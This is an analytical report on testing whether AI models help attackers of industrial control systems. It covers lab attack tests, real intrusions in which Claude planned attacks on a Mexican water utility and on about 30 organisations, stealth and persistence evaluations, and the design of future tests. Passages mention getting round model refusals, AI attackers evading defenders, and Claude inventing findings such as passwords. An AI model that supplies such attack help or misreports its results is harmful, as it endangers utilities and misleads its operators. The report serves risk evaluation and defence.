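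Anthropic describes a more physically realistic test in which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, built agent software around Claude and had it emulate attacks on a cyber-physical model of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that reconstructing one attack took three hours with Claude and would otherwise have taken several weeks. However, the researchers had built some of the attack tools into the software in advance, and reconstructing an attack is different from devising one. The result is good evidence that a model can save an expert time, but it only weakly suggests that a model could replace the expert.

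### Booz Allen's laboratory factory

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American government contractor, tested AI models on physical equipment and published preliminary findings on October 6, 2026. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* notes that the company has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells a product for defending against AI attackers.

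The testbed, in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, was modelled on a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes hundreds of IT and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm, in separate network zones like those of a working factory. The models met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives. In the fastest break-in the accounts describe, a little over 16 minutes passed between the first breach of the outer defences and the model's first actions among the controllers. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports this time.

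The accounts differ slightly on how much help the models had. According to Help Net Security, the operators supplied only the boundaries of the network. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek report, says they also gave general directions, but no source code, technical documents or advanced guidance. Citing The Register, it adds that Booz Allen used two models from leading developers and would not name them.

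The rules required a model to wait for human approval before anything physical happened. InfoCom extends this requirement to every use of a vulnerability. Approval is a sensible precaution around a moving robotic arm, and it isn't guidance. But because a person reviewed each dangerous command first, the test can't show how often an unsupervised model would have sent one that cut off its own access or shut the line down too early.

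The most impressive episodes involved working out how the plant's systems were connected. In the SCADA test, a model changed the wrong version of the operators' screen, saw that nothing had happened, then found the version the control room was using and took over the display. It also discovered that one gateway had live, logged-in connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had found. From there, an intruder could send commands to the controllers while showing the operators false readings, the combination described in Assante and Lee's second stage.

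In another test, a model noticed that a protective relay, a device that trips breakers when it senses an electrical fault, was repeatedly sending a request that nothing answered. The model recognised the relay as critical to safety and worked out how to impersonate the device the relay was trying to reach. Knowing what a relay is for is industrial knowledge that the operators had not supplied. Process knowledge would also require predicting what would happen to the factory if the relay failed to trip, and the published accounts describe no such prediction.

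In a similar case, a model found the robotic arm's programming interface, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protected zones and limits of movement, and moved it in a controlled way. This takes a good understanding of one machine, but an attacker would need to understand the whole plant to decide which movement would stop production for a week, or whether the factory could carry on without the arm.

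Some defences worked, at least for a while. Firewalls and separation between networks slowed the models, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. The models often found a way around these obstacles. They mostly relied on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords, as a skilled engineer might, so the gain was mainly in speed. Booz Allen's tests provide strong evidence that the tested models can cross from office IT into industrial equipment and operate it. The eight successes out of eight shouldn't be read as a success rate, though, because each scenario had a different objective and the models could change their approach when something failed.

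### What Frenos's percentages measure

Frenos tested whether AI models could plan attacks rather than carry them out. The company sells simulated penetration tests of industrial systems (CIO Influence, *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*), so it too gains if utilities worry about such attacks. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks the 16,980 tests of ten models into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. The headline figures come from the attack plans, which make up about 15% of the tests.

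Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, an Italian article, describes how Frenos tested the models. Frenos gave each model information about the target, the attacker's existing access, the possible actions and the goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a sequence, and the researchers checked in a simulation whether the sequence would reach the goal.

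Press reports gave two sets of results, about 90% and 18 to 32%, which belong to different models in Key4biz's account. Three of the six leading commercial models succeeded in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of their attempts, and the other three in 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ calls the lower three figures rates of "full success", which makes them look like a second way of scoring the same models. The best foreign open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, reached 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%.

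The numbers support Key4biz. All eight rates correspond to a whole number of successes if eight of the ten models made 210 attempts each and the other two made 420, which adds up to exactly 2,520. On that assumption, 92.9% is 195 out of 210, and 17.9% is 75 out of 420. Frenos may have divided the attempts some other way, but the fit would be quite a coincidence if the lower figures came from a different measure.

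Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) says that the researchers considered the three low-scoring models the most advanced in general. Those models may have refused more often. If so, an assessor would be badly wrong to read 18% as a lack of industrial knowledge, because someone who got round the refusals might see a much higher rate. None of these articles explains the low scores, and Frenos has not named the models.

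Frenos measures both coverage, the share of attack routes for which a model succeeded at least once, and consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. A model that finds a given route in 18% of attempts has an 86% chance of finding it at least once in ten independent tries. Coverage is enough for an attacker who has a good simulation of the target and can properly do what Assante and Lee call the validation phase, because they could run all ten plans and keep the one that works. An attacker without a good simulation can't tell which plan is right, so consistency matters more.

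Frenos's test probably measured some process knowledge, since a model had to understand roughly how each action contributes to a physical goal. But Frenos listed the possible actions, and choosing from a list is easier than knowing that a particular valve matters. Frenos also said that the models' plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. It stressed that the study did not show a model finding a target or carrying out an attack without human direction.

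Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, studied AI attack plans from the defender's side. In *GridStratLLM*, they used one open-source and one commercial network monitor to evaluate four leading models' plans for attacking industrial networks. They also recorded just over 24 hours of traffic, including 436 attacks, on a testbed with physical hardware, to help others train detection systems. A monitor can help defenders by detecting unusual commands on the network, but a plan that escapes it may still do no damage to a grid.

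### Forescout's exploit for a controller

Forescout, a network security company, tested whether AI could adapt an exploit for one controller to work on a similar one. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one model made by the German manufacturer WAGO. They gave Claude that exploit, the built-in software of a second model, analysis tools and a physical unit to test on.

Claude crashed the second controller fairly soon, but taking control of it was much harder. It followed false leads, analysed unrelated code and filled several sessions without finding the cause of the failures. The researchers switched to a model with a larger memory, pointed it to the flaw and helped it read the controller's software. The final stage took eight and a half hours in one session and cost $535.74 in computing. Once the exploit worked, Claude wrote two different working payloads within 12 minutes,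 but they only made the controller send network messages. When the researchers asked for a payload that would give an attacker lasting remote control, one version overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and ruined the device.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and left the controller working. The cost probably won't be a barrier for long, and TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* points out that $500 is trivial for a state. The main expense was the expert's time, which Forescout doesn't estimate.

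This was a test of exploit development on an unusually awkward computer with no physical process attached. An attacker who can run any code on a controller still needs to know what to make the controller do. In earlier work, Forescout's researchers used the same flaw in a scenario where an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge. They had to supply the knowledge of the bridge themselves, and they say the work took substantial expertise and effort.

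The ruined controller shows that a clumsy attacker can do damage by accident. A model that breaks a device every time it makes a mistake could stop a plant without understanding how the plant works, although the plant could probably recover by installing spare controllers and reloading their settings.

### The attack on Monterrey's water utility

The most relevant real attack came close to industrial equipment only by accident, and there is no evidence that it got further. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. Gambit Security recovered material from the operation showing that the attacker had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. Gambit then asked Dragos to help analyse one of the intrusions, at the water and drainage utility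 serving the Monterrey area.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and improved the tools, while the GPT models processed the stolen data. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all built on published methods. Claude kept revising it as parts failed, and also turned a basic system for controlling captured machines into a professional one within two days.

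The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude map it. Claude found a server with an industrial gateway, software that passes data between the plant's equipment and the office and can be used to monitor and control the plant. Without being told about industrial systems, it identified the gateway as a route towards the plant and marked it as an important target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the plant's control systems.

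Claude identified the gateway product, understood what it was for and looked up how people log in to it. This takes general knowledge and the ability to read a manual, and all of it belongs to Stage 1. Help Net Security overstates its importance by treating recognition of the gateway as the turning point, on the grounds that a model can now supply the knowledge whose absence has kept such attacks rare. If a password had worked, the attacker would have had to work out what to change in order to cause harm, as the intruder at the food plant had to, and nothing in the record shows how well Claude would have done this.

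Claude's contribution may still matter a great deal. The attacker had been looking for data to steal, had shown no real knowledge of industrial systems, and might have overlooked the gateway without the model. Dragos says the AI found it within hours, much faster than people usually do. If other intruders use models in the same way, more data thieves will come within reach of industrial equipment, and some may try to access it.

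Dragos also says the models provide no new industrial capability, and that it has not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure, which some commentators fear. These claims are more credible because Dragos sells tools for monitoring industrial networks and could profit from more alarming ones. But they describe attacks Dragos has investigated, so they can't rule out an ability that no attacker has yet used.

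### Disruption without process knowledge

Attackers have often disrupted physical services without understanding them, which may make knowledge of industrial control systems seem less important than it is. Since at least March 2026, according to Help Net Security, a group that American officials believe has links to Iran has reached controllers in US water systems, energy companies and government facilities. The group needed no exploit because the controllers were exposed to the internet and accepted the connections. The attackers copied project files, which record how a controller is set up, and changed the readings on operators' screens. Cybersecurity Dive mentions factories among the targets of a recent series of attacks on controllers.

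Help Net Security says that in the six months before its report on Booz Allen, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and took a British gas-turbine power plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

The ransomware gang behind the Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021 got into the company's office network with the password for an old remote-access account that had no second login check. Within about an hour of finding the ransom note, the company had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline, mainly to prevent the malware from reaching the control systems. It paid a $4.4 million ransom. The pipeline restarted after five days, during which drivers across the south-eastern United States queued for petrol and many filling stations ran out.

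The intrusion tests are directly relevant to this kind of harm, and an assessor could not conclude that a model was harmless to utilities just because it lacked process knowledge.

But the attackers had little control over how bad these incidents became. Colonial's managers decided to stop the pipeline and could restart it once they trusted their systems, because the pumps, valves and pipes were intact. At roughly 100 million gallons a day and about $2 a gallon, the pipeline would have carried some $1 billion of fuel in those five days. Most of that fuel wasn't lost, because it stayed in the pipe and at the refineries or travelled by ship and road instead. Destroying made-to-order pumps could have kept the line shut for months, and doing that on purpose takes process knowledge.

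Operators can also remove the reason for a precautionary shutdown by separating their office and control networks. After the attack, the American regulator required major pipeline companies to do this so that a pipeline could run safely even if the office network was compromised. A company that has separated its networks properly doesn't need to shut down the pipeline when ransomware infects an office computer. To stop the flow, an attacker would have to get into the control network and disrupt operations there.

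Default passwords are a harder problem, because they let an attacker send real commands. An attacker can stop a pump with the same button an operator would use. The staff can usually restart it, or run the site by hand while they regain control. Plants also have safety systems that stop equipment before it breaks, so crude interference tends to end in a shutdown lasting hours or days. Electricity grids keep spare capacity for the loss of a single power station, and Help Net Security mentions no customers who lost power because of the British plant.

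Process knowledge mainly determines how long the harm lasts and whether the attacker can choose what harm to cause. It lets an attacker get past the safety systems, pick equipment that takes months to replace, and act when the plant has no fallback. An unskilled attacker could occasionally do the same by luck, particularly at a small, poorly protected site. In an estimate of expected loss, AI that makes crude attacks easier would raise the number of attempts, whereas AI that supplies process knowledge would raise the loss from each successful attack, perhaps enormously.

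### What a test of process knowledge would contain

A good test would start after the intrusion. The model would already have full access to the control system of a simulated plant, so it couldn't fail for lack of a password, as Claude did in Monterrey, or get stuck in the office network, as Mythos Preview did in April. The simulation would need to model the physical process as well as the computers, so that pressure, temperature and flow respond realistically to each command. It would also need working safety systems, and operators who notice trouble and switch to manual control.

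The tester would state the goal as a physical result, such as keeping a town without water for a week, without listing useful actions. Most of the available commands should be harmless or trigger a safe shutdown, because if random choices often succeeded, the test would be a poor measure of knowledge.

Scoring should depend on how long the service is down and how long repairs would take. To separate knowledge from brute force, the tester needs to compare the model with a crude attacker who simply turns everything off and with an experienced engineer from that industry. If the crude attack causes C hours of lost service, the engineer's attack E hours and the model's M hours, the model's score could be (M − C) / (E − C). Suppose the crude attack causes 6 hours of lost service, the engineer's 120 and the model's 40. The model then scores 34/114, or about 30%. A model that can only turn everything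 off would score zero, even though it had disrupted the service.

The model should also have to predict the effect of each command before sending it. A model that foresees that a valve change will trip the safety system, and avoids it, has shown knowledge that a lucky success wouldn't reveal. Predictions are easy to check in large numbers, which would make the results less noisy than those from a handful of complete attacks.

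A model's first attempt should count separately from later ones. In a simulation, a model can learn by breaking the plant fifty times, while a real attacker usually gets one try unless they have built a copy to practice on. The tester could report both results, because a well-funded state might be able to afford a copy and a criminal group probably couldn't.

Testers would learn more by running the same plant from several starting points.

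| Starting point | What the model has to do | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Office network | Reach the controls, understand the plant and cause the damage | Little about process knowledge, unless the tester records where the model stopped |
| Control system, without engineering files | Work out what each register controls, then choose commands | Difficulty in understanding an unfamiliar plant |
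| Control system, with stolen engineering files | Choose commands and predict their effects | Weak process knowledge |

The third starting point is more realistic than it looks, because the purpose of Stage 1 is to steal those files, and the attackers took project files from the American controllers they reached in 2026.

To measure uplift, a tester would run a randomised study with people who can already break into networks but have never worked in a plant. Control engineers would make a useful second group. They already know the process, so if the model helps them much less than it helps the hackers, it is probably supplying that knowledge.

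A model may have read about famous industrial accidents and past attacks, so the plant should differ from any documented one in its layout, equipment sizes and safety limits. The testers should also keep the details private, because a published solution would show how to damage that type of plant.

Most of the necessary physical modelling already exists in the simulators that refineries, power stations and large waterworks use to train their staff. These simulators reproduce the plant's behaviour, including many faults, but they are usually least accurate near the point where equipment breaks, since operators train to stay well away from it. A test of deliberate damage would need engineers who know how pumps, compressors and transformers fail, and can judge whether the simulated damage would really happen and how long the repair would take.

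## Keeping hidden access for months

An attacker who knows how to damage a plant also needs access to it on the day of the attack. Breaking in just beforehand may fail, because the operator may have installed a patch or tightened security by then, so some attackers get in long in advance and wait. Keeping hidden access for months is easy to confuse with the lesser abilities of finishing a long task and keeping a foothold through a reboot.

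A long task has many steps, but the time a human would need for it is a poor guide to how long a model will take. GPT-5.5, for example, took ten minutes to solve a task estimated to take a human 12 hours.

A foothold that survives a reboot lets an attacker back into a machine after it restarts. Ordinary malware has created such footholds for decades, and setting one up can take minutes.

Persistence here means keeping hidden, working access for weeks or longer. It often relies on footholds that survive reboots, but such a foothold is of little use once the security team has found it.

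### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to China, is behind the best-documented case of long-term hidden access to infrastructure. The main public account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with the National Security Agency and the FBI.

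The group usually got in through a known or zero-day flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall or router. It stole administrators' passwords, then mostly logged in as an employee would and used tools already on the machines. Security staff call this living off the land. Antivirus software finds little because the intruders use hardly any malware. They also deleted selected log entries, and in some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours.

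Once the group had working accounts, it did little besides study the network, though it came back to the same organisations over several years to check and renew its access. It probably copied one victim's database of accounts and passwords from three servers over four years, and it copied another victim's twice in nine months. A stolen list goes out of date as staff leave and passwords change.

CISA reports indications that the group kept access to some networks for at least five years. The repeated thefts suggest that it renewed its access rather than relying on a single untouched foothold. Some victims were small organisations with limited security, and the length of access may reflect this as much as the group's skill.

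The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The American agencies infer from the group's behaviour, with high confidence, that it was preparing to move from office networks to OT and disrupt services in a crisis or war. The choice of targets doesn't fit ordinary spying, and security companies saw the group steal passwords but not other data. The group also tried manufacturers' default passwords on OT equipment, and in one confirmed case it moved into a control system and was in a position to reach a second. The inference seems sound, since a small water utility has little information that would justify years of spying.

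Persistence matters more to a saboteur than to a thief. A thief who is discovered keeps what was already stolen and loses only future thefts, but a saboteur waiting for a crisis gains nothing if the victim finds the intrusion even a week before the crisis begins.

### What a 15-hour run leaves out

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours on a network with no security team. That is good evidence that the model can pursue a goal through many setbacks, but it doesn't show whether the model can keep hidden access for months.

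Suppose an intruder has a 1% risk of discovery each day. The chance of staying hidden is then over 99% for 15 hours, about 16% for six months, and almost zero for five years. For an even chance of lasting five years, the daily risk would have to be about 0.038%. Short runs are an impractical way to demonstrate a risk that small. If a model went unnoticed in all of n one-day runs, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that its daily risk was below about 3/n, so showing that it was below 0.038% would take nearly 8,000 runs.

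During a 15-hour run, hardly any passwords expire, nobody replaces a server, and nobody reads last month's logs. The run also ends as soon as the model succeeds, so the model never has to wait.

The calculation assumes that every day is equally risky, but a real intruder runs most of the risk at a few noisy moments, such as the theft of a password database. A tester can therefore learn a lot by measuring the parts of persistence separately.

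The most obvious part of keeping hidden access is raising few alerts and leaving few traces that would make an analyst suspicious later. The access also has to survive a clean-up, when the defenders reset passwords, rebuild machines or close the original way in. The model must also keep to a consistent plan across long gaps. It doesn't need to run the whole time because a simple timer can restart it, but it then has to work from its own notes on a network that has changed.

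The last part of keeping hidden access is restraint. If each theft of the password database carried a 5% risk of discovery, an intruder who stole it three times in four years would have an 86% chance of going unnoticed, compared with about 9% for one who stole it every month.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders, each lasting about six hours. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and one of the two defending models.

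The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions came from MITRE's public profile of one of five state hacking groups, three of them Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. The defender was either Claude Opus 4.6 or Alias Robotics' much smaller model, and it had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attack began.

On the enterprise range, a technology company's network of about 20 machines, the researchers counted all ten contests as wins for the attacker. One of these wins looks generous, because the attacker held only two firewalls and the study's rule required either three machines or control of the company's accounts.

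On the military range, which links a healthcare provider and a government agency, the defenders won or drew all ten matches. In one, the attacker took over two machines, but only after the defender's session had ended. The researchers credit these results more to the range's separated networks than to its defenders. They also say that longer sessions would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had run out of new approaches. This last claim is less certain for a patient attacker, since in the group's earlier work an AI with no opponent needed about 48 hours to take over the same range.

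The attackers were not stealthy. The defenders noticed them in 13 contests, after between eight minutes and two hours, with a median of about half an hour, usually because of network scans and repeated password guesses. None of the attackers encrypted its control traffic, removed its traces or relied on the target systems' built-in tools, though several of the groups they were imitating are known for these methods.

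According to the paper's text, three attackers went undetected, but its table lists four. One of the four made more than 80,000 password guesses and went undetected only because the defender failed to look. A weak defender therefore makes a test of stealth less informative.

One behavior did resemble Volt Typhoon's. In eight of the ten enterprise contests, the attacker used a preset password to take over the defenders' own software for managing machines, so the attacker's commands looked like routine administration. The models may have done this because it was easy rather than to hide their activity.

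Detecting the attackers made little difference to the outcome. The attacker that the defender spotted after eight minutes went on to take over 12 machines, the most in the study. Changing the preset passwords in advance helped the defenders much more than reacting quickly.

### Evasion scores and simulated defenders

Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% on its evasion tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded more than twice as often as Sol on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, so evasion does not seem to improve automatically with general hacking skill. The evidence is thin, though, because the evasion tasks are short, Irregular doesn't describe them, and they are only part of a suite of 22.

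Astra had a perfect average in Irregular's other two categories, so the two tasks it never solved must both have been in evasion. How much the evasion failures matter depends on whether they were random or limited to certain kinds of action. If the model had a 52% chance of hiding each action, it would hide ten in a row about once in 700 attempts. If it could always hide some kinds of action and never others, a sensible attacker would use only the kinds it could hide.

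AgentCyberRange tests some of the other parts, but only one of its eight ranges lists persistence among the skills it requires. Liu and colleagues found that when antivirus software deleted the file an agent used for access, the agent could alter the file and quickly regain access. The agent was recovering from a very limited clean-up, in which no person looked for the cause.

The agents were much worse at restraint. They repeatedly set off honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract intruders, and left warnings in the logs. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 31.7% of the tasks that begin after the initial break-in. That figure combines ranges with and without defences and counts the machines an agent took over, whether or not the takeover triggered alerts.

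AISI's planned ranges with active response should test stealth better than Zero Energy, where nobody acts on the alerts. Balassone and colleagues plan to try more defending models and to test whether evasion tools or instructions that stress stealth make the attackers harder to detect. Their first results may understate how well a model can hide when its operator prioritizes stealth.

### Speed, intensity and control

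One argument that serious attacks require persistence starts from Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). The paper treats cyber operations as a form of subversion, because they secretly exploit an opponent's own systems, and argues that they face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation produces an effect after it starts. Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the captured system and the consequences of using it.

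An attacker has to stay secret while learning how somebody else's system works, which creates a trade-off between speed, number of targets and control. Hurrying leaves less time to learn, so mistakes and discovery become more likely. Hitting more targets gives more victims a chance to notice. Careful control takes longer and usually means fewer targets. Maschmeyer concludes that an attacker can maximise at most two of the three.

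He tests this on five Russian operations against Ukraine. The table shows four of them.

| Operation | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Partial disruption, which the commission repaired within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Blackout, over within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Partial success, over within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting destruction of data, with much unintended damage |

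The 19 months given for the 2015 blackout include preparation, and the attackers spent only about six of them inside the networks. NotPetya fits the theory well because it was fairly quick and extremely destructive, and its makers lost control of it.

The table fits less well with Maschmeyer's claim that discovery typically means failure. He records premature discovery in both grid attacks and in NotPetya, yet all three had an effect. Finding traces of an intruder helps only if somebody understands what they mean and removes the intruder in time. The sample is also small and comes from a single conflict.

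Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's low opinion of the usefulness of cyber operations ignores several factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that every operation that relies on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations become less attractive as the goal becomes more urgent and important.

### Attackers who don't need to stay

A newer objection is that a fast attacker doesn't need to stay hidden for long. The fastest break-in at Booz Allen's laboratory factory reached the controllers in about 16 minutes, while the defenders in Balassone's study typically took half an hour to notice anything. The two tests used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an attacker that fast might finish before anyone responded.

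Neslony (2026), a US Air Force officer with more than 20 years in cyber operations, argues in *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is* that the trade-off between speed, control and intensity comes from how the American force was built and is "not a law of physics". He says that a few dozen experts who can write and adapt their own tools already achieve all three at once, and that AI agents could spread their methods to everyone else.

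His main examples are small and urgent, such as locating a hostage within 30 minutes. He accepts that attacks on hardened targets, including those on Ukraine's grid, take months or years to develop. He also says that footholds prepared in advance are fragile and often unusable when they are needed. Volt Typhoon's access might therefore not have worked if it had been used.

The objection is right about harms that an attacker can achieve with almost any disruption at any time. A ransomware gang doesn't care which week a payment processor fails, and the attackers at Change Healthcare needed only nine days. Timing and long access also matter little to a vandal who finds a water company's controller on the open internet, or to an intruder whose presence frightens a company into shutting itself down. For these harms, a fast, noisy model may be as dangerous as a slow, quiet one.

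Maschmeyer's argument is stronger when the attacker needs a particular effect at a particular time. A state that wants to cut power during a military crisis can't choose the date, and utilities may be on high alert and disconnecting their remote links. Causing lasting damage also requires knowledge of the individual plant. AI can speed up reading manuals and writing code, but an intruder who wants to see how operators handle a rare fault has to wait for one.

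An attacker who could reliably break into any target on demand would have less need to keep hidden access for months. A model that can produce zero-days quickly might therefore partly replace persistence, although the attacker would still need new exploits to work the first time, at the moment when defenders are most alert.

### A test of persistence

A persistence test should last long enough to include the routine events that cut off intruders' access. Many companies install patches monthly and change important passwords every few months, so 90 days is a reasonable minimum for a full test. Shorter tests can still measure some parts of persistence.

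| Length | What the tester can measure |
|---|---|
| One day | Alerts from the break-in, password theft and movement between machines |
| Two weeks | Restraint through working days and weekends, while staff review the logs |
| 90 days | Survival after patches and password changes, and whether the model can resume its plan from notes |
| A simulated year, compressed into days | Survival after many changes to staff and machines, but not the risk of discovery by people |

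The tester could build 40 copies of a company network, with simulated employees producing ordinary traffic, and put the model into 20 of them. Professional defenders would watch all 40 without knowing which ones contained the model, because people look harder than usual when they know an intruder is present. If they reported intruders in six of the networks with the model and five of those without it, they would have done barely better than chance.

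The defenders should also work to a realistic standard. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the advice the NCSC's Peter Haigh gave after Zero Energy includes continuous monitoring and the ability to isolate and recover compromised systems while critical services keep running. The tester should schedule at least one clean-up in every network, whether or not the defenders have noticed anything.

The tester would ask the model, without advance notice, to use its access, for instance to reach a particular control computer within an hour. The main score would be the share of networks where the model had stayed unnoticed and could complete the task. If it stayed hidden in 14 of the 20 networks but reached the computer in only nine of those, it would score 45%. A team of human professionals should attempt the same test, to show whether a low score reflects a weak model or a very hard network.

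Even if the defenders missed the model in all 20 networks, the tester could be 95% confident only that its risk of discovery over 90 days was below about 14%. Five years contain about 20 such periods, and at a 14% risk in each, the model would have only about a 5% chance of staying hidden throughout. The test could support a claim about 90 days of hidden access, but not about the five years that CISA reports.

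A ninety-day test could also still be running when the next model is ready for testing. AISI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. A developer could run the one-day and two-week tests before a release and continue the longest one afterwards, and could add safeguards if the model stayed hidden. The model would be cheap to run because it would be idle most of the time. Most of the money would go on the defenders, and replacing them with AI would be risky until someone had checked that the AI defenders notice more than Balassone's did.

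## Striking many targets together

An intruder who hides in one water company for years can usually shut down only that company. To do much more damage without finding a chokepoint, an attacker has to hit several targets, in either a mass attack or a coordinated one.

In a mass attack, the attacker repeats the same action on whoever is vulnerable, for example by trying common passwords on every login page of a certain type. In a coordinated attack, the attacker chooses the targets and arranges for the effects to combine or coincide. The difference matters most when an attempt fails, because a mass attacker moves on to the next address, while a coordinated attacker may lose the whole operation. For example, an attacker who needs to disable three power stations to black out a region might cause no blackout by disabling only two.

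### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, an attacker tried to destroy equipment and data at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, concludes in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that one attacker was behind all of it, and blames a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. The security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack to a different group, with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026).

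Each farm joins the grid at an unstaffed substation, where a controller reports to the regional grid company and takes commands from it. Every site had a Fortinet FortiGate firewall, which also let staff log in remotely with only a password. After taking control of the firewalls, the attacker used the manufacturers' default passwords to get into most of the equipment behind them, then disabled the controllers and the devices that carry their messages. The attacker probably used scripts for some of this, because devices at individual sites failed in the order of their network addresses.

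The attacker chose the timing deliberately. They had changed settings on some operators' computers on 8 December, and had scanned every site with a certain make of controller on Christmas Day. The first signs of an intruder at the heat and power plant dated from March, though CERT Polska could not confirm that this was the same attacker.

The manufacturer had no connection with the other victims. Its firewall settings had leaked on a forum that criminals use, and CERT Polska considers the company a target of opportunity. The attack happened at the same time as the others but added nothing to their effect on the energy supply. CERT Polska also thinks a language model wrote part of the file-destroying script used there. The script's method looks like an attempt to save time, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file.

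### Why there was no blackout

Nobody lost electricity in the Polish attack. The attacker destroyed the equipment that grid companies use to monitor and control the wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating. In Ukraine in 2015, by contrast, the attackers opened the breakers and cut off power. CERT Polska says the attacker in Poland had enough access to put generation at risk, so it is unclear whether the attacker did not know how to stop generation or did not try.

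CERT Polska says that losing the output of all 30 farms together would not have affected the stability of the Polish grid at the time. The linked grids of continental Europe keep enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of about 3,000 megawatts. If each farm had been supplying 30 megawatts, an invented figure, the 30 farms would have supplied 900 megawatts in total, and the attacker would have needed about 100 such farms to use up the reserve. The farms would also have had to stop at nearly the same moment, because operators can replace power that is lost gradually over an afternoon.

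The heat and power plant was a much more valuable target, but the attack on its office computers failed. The plant's endpoint protection detected files changing and stopped the destruction on more than 100 machines where the malware was already running. The attacker tried a slightly altered version the same day, but that also failed.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes another attack that day, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attacker stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, starting while the attacker was still in the network. Customers did not lose heat or power.

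The attacker struck dozens of sites in one day, which takes planning and a good deal of access. But most of the sites were small, and the attacks on the two large ones failed or caused only a short stoppage. The number of targets hit is therefore a poor measure of harm.

### Breadth with AI help

AI has already helped attackers work on many targets at once. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese and state-sponsored. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, or about one target in six if that means five.

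Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. It bases this on the speed and volume of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that the figure met with scepticism. Anthropic used the case to argue that defenders need AI too.

People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. If staff time had been the group's only limit, reducing human effort to 10–20% of the total would have let the same people handle five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller because people had to check Claude's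 findings, which it often overstated and sometimes invented, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work.

In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude kept separate records for each target and worked on several in parallel. Spying doesn't usually require more than this, because each stolen file is valuable whether or not the other thefts succeed. The intruder who used AI to break into nine Mexican government bodies could also profit from each one separately. The GTG-1002 campaign is good evidence that AI lets a small team attack many chosen targets, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can combine the effects of those attacks.

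AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a much clearer mass attack. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money, got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. The attacker looked for management pages open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. Amazon, which sells security tools, did not see the attacker exploit any software flaws in the firewalls.

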